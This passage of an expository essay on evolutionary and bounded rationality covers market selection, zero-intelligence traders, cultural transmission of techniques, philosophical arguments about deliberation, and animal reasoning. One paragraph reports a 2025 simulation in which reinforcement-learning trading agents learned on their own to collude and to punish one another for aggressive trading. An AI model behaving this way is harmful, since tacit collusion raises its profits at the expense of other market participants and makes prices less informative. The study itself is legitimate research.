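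A firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which Alchian took to mean doing better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Long survival doesn't prove skill either. Alchian illustrated this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss no longer leads. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand years if their heirs continued the game.

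Real firms also copy one another. Alchian thought this explained many business customs, such as setting a price by adding a fixed percentage to costs. A firm that copies badly may find something better by accident, which others then copy. In his analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection. But he doubted that the process leads to the best result. He gave the example of a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

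### From survival to maximisation

Milton Friedman defended as-if maximisation in 1953. He argued that firms behave as if they were maximising their returns, because a firm that fell far short of this would probably not last long. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had calculated the angles, and to the leaves on a tree, which lie as if each had sought as much sunlight as possible.

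Alchian argued only that economists can predict which kinds of firm will do better when conditions change, but both sides in the later debate have claimed him as an ally. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of his early work, evolutionary economists credit his paper with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) presents him as a forerunner of behavioural economics because he denied that firms can operate as rational profit maximisers.

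Friedman had allowed that a firm's behaviour might come from habit, chance or anything else. In 1964 the economist Sidney Winter replied that Friedman's argument fails if the behaviour comes from chance alone. If a firm chooses its methods each year by tossing a coin, a good year does not make another more likely, so competition has nothing to preserve. Alchian's travellers differ because each stays on the same road.

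Profitable firms must also grow for their methods to spread. An owner who spends her profits on holidays stays in business, but her firm doesn't grow. In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Winter and Richard Nelson treated routines as the equivalent of genes. Routines are a firm's settled ways of doing things, such as setting prices or training staff.

Selection among routines can be very slow. If firms with a better routine grow 2 per cent a year faster than the others and start with 1 per cent of the market, they need about 230 years to reach half of it. Where technology or prices change every decade, another routine may become the best long before this one has taken over. Adaptable firms may also have closed before conditions change, if staying flexible cost money and brought no benefit while conditions were stable. Friedman's argument is therefore most convincing for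 simple, repeated decisions in stable industries.

### Do markets favour accurate forecasters?

Selection should work faster in financial markets, where money passes quickly from traders who are wrong to traders who are right. In *Rationality*, Blume and Easley (2007) think it reasonable to assume that traders who handle probabilities badly either do not survive for long or are too few to affect prices. But they say this assumption should be tested against market data, and their theoretical work shows that it holds only under some conditions.

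Suppose that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Investors can buy one asset that pays only after heads and another that pays only after tails. Ann knows the true odds, while Ben believes that they are even. Both save the same share of their wealth each round and divide it between the assets according to the probabilities they believe in. After heads, Ann's wealth relative to Ben's changes by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and after tails by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Over 100 rounds with 60 heads, the total factor is

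1.2⁶⁰ · 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 7.5

In the long run Ann owns nearly everything, and prices come to reflect the true odds.

Ben can still win if he saves more. If he saves 97 per cent of his wealth each round and Ann saves 95 per cent, her relative wealth also changes by a factor of 0.95/0.97 each round. After the same 100 rounds, it has fallen to about 93 per cent of its starting value, and it tends to keep falling. For investors like these, the one who takes over has the highest value of

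ln β − Σ p(s) · ln(p(s) / q(s))

where β is the share of wealth saved, p(s) is the true probability of result s and q(s) is the probability the investor believes in. The sum is zero for correct beliefs and positive for mistaken ones. For Ben it is 0.020, which his extra saving just outweighs.

Ann and Ben's way of dividing their savings is best for people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. In 1992 Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that an investor with a different attitude to risk can be driven out of the market by one with mistaken beliefs, even if her own beliefs are correct and everyone saves at the same rate. This happens because her attitude to risk leads her to choose investments that grow more slowly in the long run.

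Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, studied investors who also choose how much to save. They found that attitudes to risk no longer affect who survives if the economy's total resources stay within limits and markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible event. Among equally patient investors, those with the most accurate beliefs then take over. But in incomplete markets, an investor whose mistaken beliefs lead her to save more can drive out one whose beliefs are correct.

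Accurate traders may also run out of money before prices correct. They may even do better by going along with others' errors, as Bhui and colleagues explain with two games. In the "beauty contest", each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and in the only Nash equilibrium everyone guesses 0. Suppose that half of a large group guess 50 without thinking, and the other half know this. The second half should guess 25 rather than 0, because the average is then 37.5, and two-thirds of that is 25. Similarly, traders who recognise a bubble may buy anyway, hoping to sell before prices fall.

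In the other game, firms decide whether to enter a market with limited room. If there is room for 60 firms and 20 enter without thinking, the rest do best if only 40 more enter, so the total is still 60. Rational players offset other players' mistakes when they gain by doing the opposite of what others do, and amplify those mistakes when they gain by doing the same.

### Buyers who choose at random

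The law of demand, by which people buy less of a good when its price rises, may not require selection or reasoning. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered buyers who spend their whole income but choose at random among the combinations of goods they can afford. A buyer with an income of 12 can afford between 0 and 12 units of a good priced at 1. If every amount is equally likely, such buyers take 6 units on average. If the price rises to 2, they can afford at most 6 units and take 3 on average, so demand falls even though nobody is maximising anything.

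The price rise makes the buyers poorer, but that explains only part of the drop. Suppose other goods always cost 1 per unit, so that at first the buyers buy 6 units of each on average. When the price of the first good rises to 2, suppose their income also rises to 18, just enough to buy the old combination. They can now afford up to 9 units of the first good and buy 4.5 on average, down from 6.

The result holds only on average. Without the extra income, if each person chooses afresh after the price rise, one in four will buy more than before. The model also implies that doubling the price halves average purchases of every good. Real buyers cut back much less on salt than on restaurant meals, and explaining the difference requires knowing something about what they want. Becker's argument therefore shows that the slope of a demand curve is poor evidence of rational choice, but it doesn't show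 that preferences are irrelevant.

### Zero-intelligence traders

Becker's buyers took prices as given. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes how he and Dhananjay Gode came to study random traders who also set the prices. In the late 1980s, students in Sunder's course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University traded in a double auction, where buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Each of the six buyers knew what a unit was worth to him, and each of the six sellers knew what it cost her, but nobody knew the supply and demand curves. The curves crossed at a price of 82 to 86 dollars, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

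The students then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked their teachers to enter one too. Gode and Sunder's program had one line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and the good's value to that buyer, so neither could trade at a loss. The programs had no memory and did not learn. In a market of twelve copies, prices varied more than among the students, but still came close to the predicted level.

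Even more surprisingly, the market of random programs had an efficiency of about 99 per cent, virtually the same as the students' market. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. If a buyer who values a unit at 90 dollars buys it from a seller whose cost is 34, they gain 56 dollars between them, whatever the price. If a buyer who values it at 70 gets it instead, 20 dollars of the possible gain is lost. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for an error in their software and found many, but none that changed the result. They published it in 1993 under the name "zero-intelligence" trading.

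A simplified market helps explain how random offers can have this effect. One seller has a unit that costs her nothing, and one buyer values it at 1. If each names a random price between 0 and 1, the bid reaches the ask half the time, so a single round captures half the possible gain on average. If they can keep trying, they will eventually trade.

Now add a large crowd of buyers who value the unit at only v, which is less than 1. If the unit goes to a buyer picked at random, somebody in the crowd will almost certainly get it, and if v is close to 0, nearly all the gain is lost. Suppose instead that the highest bidder gets it and has to keep to the bid. With so many people in the crowd, their highest bid will be close to v. The buyer who values the unit at 1 bids less than this with probability v, and the loss is then 1 − v. The expected loss is therefore

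v · (1 − v)

which is never more than one quarter. Two rules, that bids are binding and that the highest bid wins, thus guarantee an efficiency of at least 75 per cent, although no trader has become any cleverer. A crowd that values the unit at little rarely wins it, and a crowd that values it highly does little harm by winning. Sunder reports that letting the seller make asks as well raises the minimum to 81 per cent.

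Market rules can also make up for errors of reasoning. Sunder cites simulations with Karim Jamal of asset markets in which traders had imperfect information. Some traders updated their beliefs by the laws of probability, and others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased, but prices moved towards the same equilibrium with either kind of trader. But market rules do not always work so well. Efficiency fell when traders held stocks of goods between several linked markets.

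### What the traders contribute

A market can be highly efficient without having stable prices. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among zero-intelligence traders, who name prices at random, can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50, every buyer has a value of 100, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition between sellers should push the price down to 50. These traders never trade below 50 but often trade well above it, so their average price stays too high however long the market runs.

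Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that zero-intelligence traders' prices converge, even in Gode and Sunder's own kind of market. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for zero-intelligence traders and 1.70 for people. The zero-intelligence traders' prices tend to draw closer together during a period, as buyers with high values and sellers with low costs complete their trades and drop out. But everyone comes back at the start of the next period, and prices vary as widely as before.

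Their other objection concerns the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder treated as a budget constraint and therefore as part of the market's discipline. A buyer who values a unit at 90 dollars and has 150 can afford to bid 140. The market's organisers have good reason to reject bids she cannot pay, but no reason to stop her making a bad bargain, which they could not recognise anyway because her value is private. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the restriction is part of the trader's behaviour, since she is refusing deals that would leave her worse off.

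This seems right, and it matters because random traders without the restriction did not produce efficient markets. The restriction is still much weaker than maximising profit, since a trader who obeys it will accept a gain of one cent when a gain of 50 dollars is available. More accurately, the 1993 result shows that good market rules and traders who avoid losses can together produce nearly all the possible gains, without any trader looking for the best price.

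*Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeats Gode and Sunder's 1993 simulations and finds that the results depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the market's procedures. In their market, each trade cancelled all the unaccepted offers, so everyone got another chance to name a good price. Marco LiCalzi and Paolo Pellizzari removed this feature in *Zero-intelligence trading without resampling* (2008). Without it, avoiding losses was no longer enough for high efficiency, and learning improved the results considerably.

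Steady prices seem to require some learning, but not much. Dave Cliff designed "zero-intelligence plus" traders, which raise or lower their profit margins in response to recent offers and trades. *ZIP60* cites experiments in which these traders outperformed people in markets that contained both. Gjerstad and Shachat describe another program that uses past offers to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. The median standard deviation of prices with this program was 1.74, almost the same as with people.

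A trader can also earn more by using a more complex strategy than the others. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, first found equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies. They then searched a much larger set using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour to increase its reward, and found strategies that did better against the simple traders. A market can therefore be efficient even when its traders could do better by changing their strategies.

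Such changes may make the whole market work less well. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated well-informed traders that used reinforcement learning. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. They did this without communicating or being told to collude. In some conditions they learned to punish one another for aggressive trading. In others they all gave up aggressive strategies after unlucky results, like the diner who never goes back to a good restaurant.

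### Recipes that nobody can explain

Cultures can preserve solutions that individuals would struggle to find or even recognise. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare it. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, the starch and the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for about two days before baking them. Grating mixes the compounds with an enzyme in the plant that breaks them down, which releases the cyanide. Washing, waiting and heating remove it.

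A cook who relied on her own trials might well abandon this procedure. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness, so shortening the work would seem to save hours without doing harm. The harm from the remaining cyanide can take years to appear, and by then she would have little reason to blame the manioc. A cook who copies every step without asking what it is for is safer. The Portuguese brought manioc to Africa without the procedure, and chronic cyanide poisoning still occurs there.

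The case shows that the full procedure is hard to discover alone, but nobody recorded how the Tukanoans' ancestors discovered it. They may have understood part of the problem, since bitterness is a useful warning and they could see who fell ill after eating badly prepared roots.

Bhui and colleagues point out that copying respected people can produce behaviour that looks like the result of weighing costs and benefits, even though nobody weighed them. Henrich's 2004 model shows how such copying can also improve a technique. In each generation, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures how much. The skill of the best person then changes on average by

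−α + β · (ln N + 0.577)

per generation. The second term is the average advantage of the best copy over a typical one, which is larger in a larger group. With α = 5 and β = 1, a group of 50 loses about 0.5 units of skill per generation, while a group of 200 gains about 0.9. In the larger group, somebody usually does better than the original, if only by a lucky mistake, and becomes the person to copy next.

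The model implies that small, isolated groups may lose techniques. Henrich used it to explain why archaeologists find simpler tools in Tasmania from the period after rising seas cut it off from Australia, but other researchers dispute that population size explains such changes. More contact does not always help. Bhui and colleagues cite evidence that people who are too closely connected may explore less, and that very strict norms can suppress the variation that copying depends on.

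The choice of whom to copy is crucial in the model, and an experiment supports this. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Bill Thompson and colleagues (2022) asked 3,450 people to put a hidden sequence of numbers in order. There were 20 populations, each with 12 generations, and each generation could learn from the one before. A few people discovered efficient methods that computer scientists already knew. These methods tended to survive when learners could choose whom to learn from. Otherwise, they often died out, and simpler, less effective methods that were easier to pass on replaced them.

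### The wheel experiment

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether a technique can improve when people's understanding of it does not. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in 14 chains of five people. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two. To measure understanding separately, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would go faster.

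Two physical effects matter. A balanced wheel of mass m and radius R that rolls down a height h without slipping reaches a speed v given by

v² = 2gh / (1 + I / (mR²))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and I is the moment of inertia, which falls as the weights move closer to the axle. Moving all the weights inwards therefore makes the wheel faster. But the wheel can also get a useful push at the start if it is slightly unbalanced, with its centre of mass in the right place. The fastest designs have to combine both effects.

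The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' predictions did not get more accurate. In another set of chains, each person could also write down a theory for the next person, but the wheels did not improve noticeably faster or slower. Most people wrote about only one of the two effects, and their successors explored a narrower range of designs. Someone who inherited a theory about inertia tended to understand inertia better but the centre of mass worse.

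François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*. In a partial replication, they found that understanding did increase along the chains as the wheels got faster. They argue that social learning is not enough, and that people need technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave, to learn and improve techniques.

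Their result makes it doubtful that understanding generally stays the same while techniques improve. But an increase in both does not show that understanding caused the improvement, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also gets a better example to learn from. To test whether it did, an experiment would have to raise some participants' understanding without showing them better wheels, and then check whether their chains improve faster. Derex's participants also knew that they wanted a faster wheel, could see how fast each one rolled, and chose what to change, so they were not working blindly.

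Understanding also seems to be partial outside the laboratory. For *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology* (2021), Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza men in Tanzania about the bows they make and hunt with. The men understood only some of the bows' mechanics.

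## Does acting rationally require deliberation?

A Tukanoan cook who copies every step of the manioc recipe keeps her family safe, even if she does not know which steps remove the cyanide. Philosophers disagree about whether such success is enough to make an act rational. One long tradition calls an act rational only if it comes from thinking about what to do. The best-known objection is that nobody could ever meet this requirement.

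### The regress argument

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", under which an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a rule and then applies it. A chef, on this view, has to recite the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle objected that people can also consider rules well or badly, so considering one would itself need an earlier act of considering. In 2012 Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a similar argument about acting for reasons, using "deliberation" for voluntary thinking about what to do. Applied to rationality, it runs as follows:

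1. An act is rational only if it results from rational deliberation.
2. Deliberating is itself an act.
3. Deliberation is therefore rational only if it results from earlier rational deliberation, which requires still earlier deliberation, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of deliberations before acting.
5. Therefore no act is ever rational.

Hardly anyone accepts the conclusion, because if no act were rational, we could not use the word "rational" to distinguish a careful investor from a reckless one. One of the premises must therefore be false.

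The premise that deliberating is an act seems open to doubt, since thoughts often just occur to people, and deliberation may start with such a thought and need nothing before it. But Ryle asks why a man about to swim out to someone drowning thinks of a moral rule and not of a recipe or a law of logic. If the relevant thought just occurs to him, some process other than deliberation has already picked it out. He then has to apply the rule to his case, which takes good sense that no further rule can supply. A soldier does not become a shrewd general just by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles of strategy. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that acting for reasons must be possible through processes that are not voluntary.

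The premise about endless series has a mathematical exception. If the last deliberation took a second and each earlier one took half as long as the one after it, the whole series would take two seconds. But a brain couldn't complete such a series, because a nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and after ten halvings a deliberation would be too short to contain even one.

Some theorists accept the endless series of decisions about how to decide and look for its limit. In 1991 Barton Lipman showed that the series can converge on a single problem that contains all the options. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, objects that this has little to do with the problem a person with limited time faces, because each extra level takes more work to solve than the one below it and soon adds almost nothing.

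The remaining premise is that every rational act needs rational deliberation behind it. Dropping "rational" before "deliberation" would stop the regress, but then a silly plan would be enough to make an act rational. Counting deliberation from years ago, such as a driver's decision always to check her mirror, does not help either, because that decision was also an act and would need its own rational deliberation. For Ryle, what makes acts sensible is "not their parentage but their procedure", meaning how people carry them out rather than what came before them.

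The argument establishes only that if any acts are rational, some are rational without prior rational deliberation. It doesn't establish which ones, or imply that undeliberated behaviour such as a sneeze is rational. It also doesn't refute the weaker requirement that a rational agent must be able to recognise a reason for the act.

### Huckleberry Finn

Arpaly's best-known example is of someone who deliberates and does better by not acting on his conclusion. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Miss Watson, Jim's owner, and sets off in a canoe to report him. Two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot bring himself to, and says the man is white. Afterwards he despises himself for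 being weak.

Jonathan Bennett discussed the episode in 1974 as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Arpaly gave Huck more credit. In her reading, Huck's time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. Jim is a person, which is a good reason not to hand him over, and Huck responds to that reason even though he believes he is doing wrong.

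Arpaly makes the same point about rationality outside morality. A student called Emily is convinced that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she grows restless and unhappy and eventually leaves. Suppose that the programme is wrong for her, given everything else she wants and believes, and that the facts that make it wrong cause her unhappiness. Emily thinks she is giving in to a mood. According to Arpaly, leaving is more rational than staying would have been, because Emily's feelings responded to reasons that her judgement left out.

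A sceptic can reply that Huck only felt pity, which would have moved him whether or not he had a good reason. The novel contains evidence for both readings. Shortly before he meets the armed men, Huck plays a trick on Jim, sees how much it has hurt him and apologises, which suggests that he has begun to take Jim's feelings seriously. But earlier he tried to send help to a gang of murderers stranded on a sinking steamboat because he felt sorry for them. Arpaly's argument needs only a possible Huck whose behaviour depends on whether he has a good reason, whatever Twain intended. Such a boy would protect Jim where pity alone would not, such as when Jim showed no distress.

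### Responding to reasons as reasons

Arpaly's opponents can accept the regress argument and still deny that a useful reflex is rational. They can start from Ryle himself, who would not call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a trained circus seal intelligent for performing its tricks perfectly, because intelligence requires an agent "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them". An intelligent agent is ready to notice its mistakes and correct them.

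Blinking when something rushes towards the eye is an excellent response shaped by natural selection. But people also blink when a friend's hand stops short of their face, even if they know that it will. Someone acting for a reason will stop if the facts change so that the reason no longer applies, whereas the reflex continues because only the cue controls it. An ant has the same limitation if it would carry a live nestmate to the refuse heap because of a chemical on the nestmate's body.

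Some philosophers therefore require an agent to recognise the reason for which it acts, which McAninch (2015) calls the guidance condition. The condition is meant to explain why people are answerable for what they do, since a person would not have to justify an act that merely happened in her. McAninch notes critics' objection that the regress returns if recognising a reason is a separate mental act that must come first. It does not return if the recognition is part of how the agent acts. In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser proposes that acting for reasons involves taking something as a reason. His account lies between the view that desires and beliefs are enough and the view that deliberation is necessary.

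Without some requirement of this kind, rationality becomes very common. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, point out that if effective pursuit of a goal were enough, a digestive system might count as rational, and so would an addict who maximised his intake of a drug. Judging behaviour by fitness excludes the addict but includes every successful plant. These two standards are Kacelnik's economic and biological senses of rationality. Melis and Monsó accept them for other purposes, but not for settling whether animals are rational in the sense philosophers usually mean.

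### Between reflex and reflection

In *Minimal rationality*, Dretske (2006) used the term for doing things for reasons, which he distinguished from doing them for good reasons. An agent is minimally rational if what it thinks explains what it does, even if the thought is foolish and the agent never deliberates. One of Dretske's examples is a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, becomes sick, and afterwards refuses a harmless butterfly that looks the same. The bird is mistaken, but it has its own reason for refusing. A plant that changes the colour of its flowers when a different pollinator becomes common behaves usefully, but it is not minimally rational because the change isn't explained by anything the plant thinks.

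For Dretske, the bird's inner state gets this role from the bird's own learning. The state controls the bird's behaviour because of what it indicated in the bird's past. His distinction between learned and innate aversions is disputable, because a bird born with the same aversion could behave in exactly the same way. Still, learning connects the behaviour to something that happened to this particular bird, and a bird that learned the aversion may also be able to unlearn it.

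Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, looks instead at how flexibly an animal connects means and ends. If an animal can try a different means when one fails, and can act differently on the same perception depending on what it intends, then in her view it can have reasons of its own without having any concept of them. The rats that stopped pressing a lever once the food it delivered disgusted them come close to meeting this standard, while a rat with a fixed habit does not.

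Melis and Monsó think some animals may meet even the strictest standard, which they apply to beliefs. A gazelle that sees no predators at a waterhole might start to drink, then hear a rustle and run. The rustle is an overriding defeater, which is evidence that an earlier belief is false, and the gazelle can respond to it without thinking about evidence. An undermining defeater gives a reason to drop a belief without showing that the opposite is true, as when someone discovers that her informant is a liar. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal can respond to an undermining defeater only if it can identify something as evidence and judge it to be misleading, which are the two abilities they take the strict view to demand.

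They found no experiment designed to test for this, but several that bear on it:

- In 1988 researchers repeatedly played a recording of one vervet monkey's call for "another group is near" when there was no other group. Listeners learned to ignore it. They also soon ignored a different call with a similar meaning from the same monkey, while still attending to other monkeys.
- In a 2015 study, dogs stopped following a person's directions to food after that person had misled them. They did follow a new person's directions, so they had not simply grown tired of the game.
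- In a 2016 study, chimpanzees chose between a large grape behind a lens that shrank it and a small grape behind a lens that magnified it. Every chimpanzee tested managed to get the large one.

The dogs may only have associated one person with disappointment. The monkeys paid less attention to the unreliable caller but did not immediately ignore the new call. Simple learning is a less likely explanation for the chimpanzees' choices. They could have learned to pick whichever grape looked smaller, but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such a rule. They seem to have understood that the grapes were not the size they looked.

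Animals may also be able to check their own thinking without having thoughts about it. In *Rationality and metacognition in non-human animals*, Proust (2006) describes metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, as a form of control that relies on feedback. She treats rationality as a disposition of creatures that use cognition to stay alive in changing conditions. A creature with a bad strategy is still rational in this broad sense if it revises the strategy after errors. She excludes bacteria because they survive without cognition. Her account explains why flexibility matters without requiring language or reflection. But it makes rationality a property of the agent over time, so it may not settle whether any single act was rational.

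### Finding the best program

People who design machines face the regress in a practical form, because every step of thinking takes time. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility, from type II, which maximises it after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A type II chess program would examine the positions that led it to the best move it could find in the time available. But Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that working out which positions to examine also takes time, and may be harder than choosing the move.

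They avoid this by looking for the best program, not the best act or the best deliberation. Let M be a machine, E the range of environments it may face, with their probabilities, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E)

where argmax picks out the program with the highest value of V among all those that M can run. The utility function belongs to the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it.

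Their example is a machine that reads addresses and must send each letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. When it does, the machine uses the best answer it has finished, and scores zero if it has none.

| Program | Expected earnings |
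|---|---|
| 2-second method only | 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.16 |
| 5-second method only | 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second method only | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| 2-second method, then 5-second | 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.25 |
| 2-second method, then 7-second | 0.2 · 0.7 + 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.21 |

No other order does better than 0.25. A machine that always uses the 5-second method is therefore bounded-optimal, although it never considers whether to think for longer; the designer made that comparison in advance.

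Bounded optimality only compares programs, so it does not matter whether the best one was found by reasoning, selection or learning. The regress therefore does not extend to the designer, who also has limited time. No designer could try every program, even for a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, which is Russell and Subramanian's example for chess. The number of different programs it can hold has about 20 million digits. Outside simple cases like the letter sorter, bounded optimality is more a standard for judging programs than a method for finding them.

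### Judging acts and deliberation separately

A good method will sometimes produce a bad choice. Thorstad's example is a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles of her conference, has three stars and includes breakfast. This saves hours of searching, but she may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and then pay nearly $150 for a barely adequate one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight wrote of such cases that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational", which sounds like a contradiction.

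Simon's process standard removes the contradiction because it counts the traveller's booking as rational on the grounds that her method was sensible. Thorstad thinks this hides real mistakes. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when the right answer is 5. It may still be sensible not to check every quick answer. If a check takes a minute, a mistake wastes ten minutes and quick answers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, then skipping the check loses half a minute on average, which is less than the minute it saves. Not checking is then rational, but the answer of 10 cents is still a mistake, and people usually withdraw it when someone points out the error.

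Another solution is to lower the standard and accept any choice that is good enough. Thorstad also rejects this, because it would allow someone to sell her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk.

His own proposal, level separation, is to judge acts and ways of deciding separately. A booking is rational if no other booking has higher expected utility, and a way of deciding is rational if no other way has higher expected utility after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. The traveller therefore decided rationally but made an irrational booking. Level separation also stops the regress, because whether an act is rational no longer depends on the deliberation before it. A person faces a few separate problems, such as what to do and how long to think about it, and can solve each without first solving an endless series.

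The drawback is that people who did their best may still have acted irrationally. Thorstad describes a mother who borrows too much because work and urgent bills take up all her attention, and whose family then loses its home. He calls the loan irrational but her use of attention rational, and argues that the second judgement often matters more, for instance when deciding whether society owes the family help. Some readers will find it harsh to call the loan irrational when she had no time to work out that it was a mistake. But the separate judgements make clear that more time or better advice would help her, rather than better character.

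### Genes against persons

An act can also serve one goal while harming another. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, but selection favours the sting because it can help copies of her genes survive in the rest of the hive. In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich argued that people are in a similar position. Many human impulses evolved because they helped genes get copied, and some of these, such as the craving for sweet food, can now ruin a person's health. Stanovich thought rationality should be judged by the person's goals, so biologically adaptive behaviour can be irrational.

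This is a strong objection to treating "adaptive" and "rational" as the same thing. Second-order rationality is always relative to a goal, so the objection does not count against it, but anyone who uses the term must state whose goal they mean. The objection also raises a difficulty for Stanovich, because selection influenced all human desires, and the person who craves cake really does want it. He answers by giving special weight to the desires that people endorse on reflection. Deliberation then has a part in rationality, in assessing goals, even if most acts do not need it.

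In a 2013 paper, Stanovich claimed that humans are sometimes less consistent than other animals because their minds are more complex. In *Cognition and Rationality*, Zilhão describes one of the experiments behind this claim, which used the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a reward, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Chimpanzees nearly always made selfish offers and accepted almost anything above zero. People often reject low offers as unfair, which costs them money.

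Zilhão doubts that inconsistent choices make humans exceptional, because other animals' choices can also look inconsistent, depending on how researchers describe the options. He adds that natural selection favours genes that leave more copies, so it need not produce individuals with consistent preferences.

### When a bad temper pays

Rejecting an unfair offer may be less foolish than it looks. Suppose the players divide £10. A player known to accept anything may get an offer of £1, while one known to reject anything below £4 is likely to get £4. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that being obviously rational can be a disadvantage in a conflict, because opponents can exploit it. The philosopher Derek Parfit later illustrated this with a robber who threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily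 insane, so the robber's threats no longer influence what he does.

Robert Frank, another economist, proposed in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that ordinary emotions can do the same. In his example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Jones could recover it by taking Smith to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. Smith can steal the briefcase safely if he thinks Jones cares only about money, but he leaves it alone if he knows Jones would be furious enough to sue anyway.

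The temper saves the owner money only if it deters enough thieves. A calm owner loses $200 whenever someone wants his briefcase. An angry owner loses $300, but only to thieves who steal it anyway. If u is the share of thieves who are not deterred, the angry owner loses less on average when 300u < 200, or when u is below two thirds. Thieves must also be able to recognise the temper in advance. Frank pointed to signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing and facial expressions. If anyone could fake fury convincingly, these signs would soon stop deterring thieves.

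Suppose that the temper does deter most thieves, but one steals the briefcase anyway and Jones takes him to court. If only money counts, the views differ as follows:

| View | Jones's temper | His day in court |
|---|---|---|
| Level separation, extended to dispositions | Rational | Irrational, because it costs $300 to recover $200 |
| Acts inherit their status from the disposition | Rational | Rational |
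| Bounded optimality | Part of the best program | No separate verdict |
| Rationality requires recognising reasons | Useful | Not rational if blind rage drives him |

The philosopher David Gauthier defended a version of the second view. Parfit rejected it, holding that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Parfit's position fits the case better. Once the theft has happened, going to court can no longer deter this thief, and if it deters others, that is a further benefit to include in the calculation. Bounded optimality needs an adjustment to cover this case, because in Russell and Subramanian's definitions the environment responds to what an agent does, not to what program it runs. A thief could therefore learn about Jones's temper only from how Jones had behaved earlier, including the look on his face.

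The temper is second-order rational if selection or upbringing preserved it because it deterred people. Frank's argument shows how that could have happened, but not that it did. Frank also assumes that Jones cares only about money. If Jones would gladly pay $100 to see a thief punished, going to court is not against his interest, and an observer could not easily tell from his actions alone whether he had lost his temper or got what he wanted.

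## How can a goal be identified from behaviour alone?

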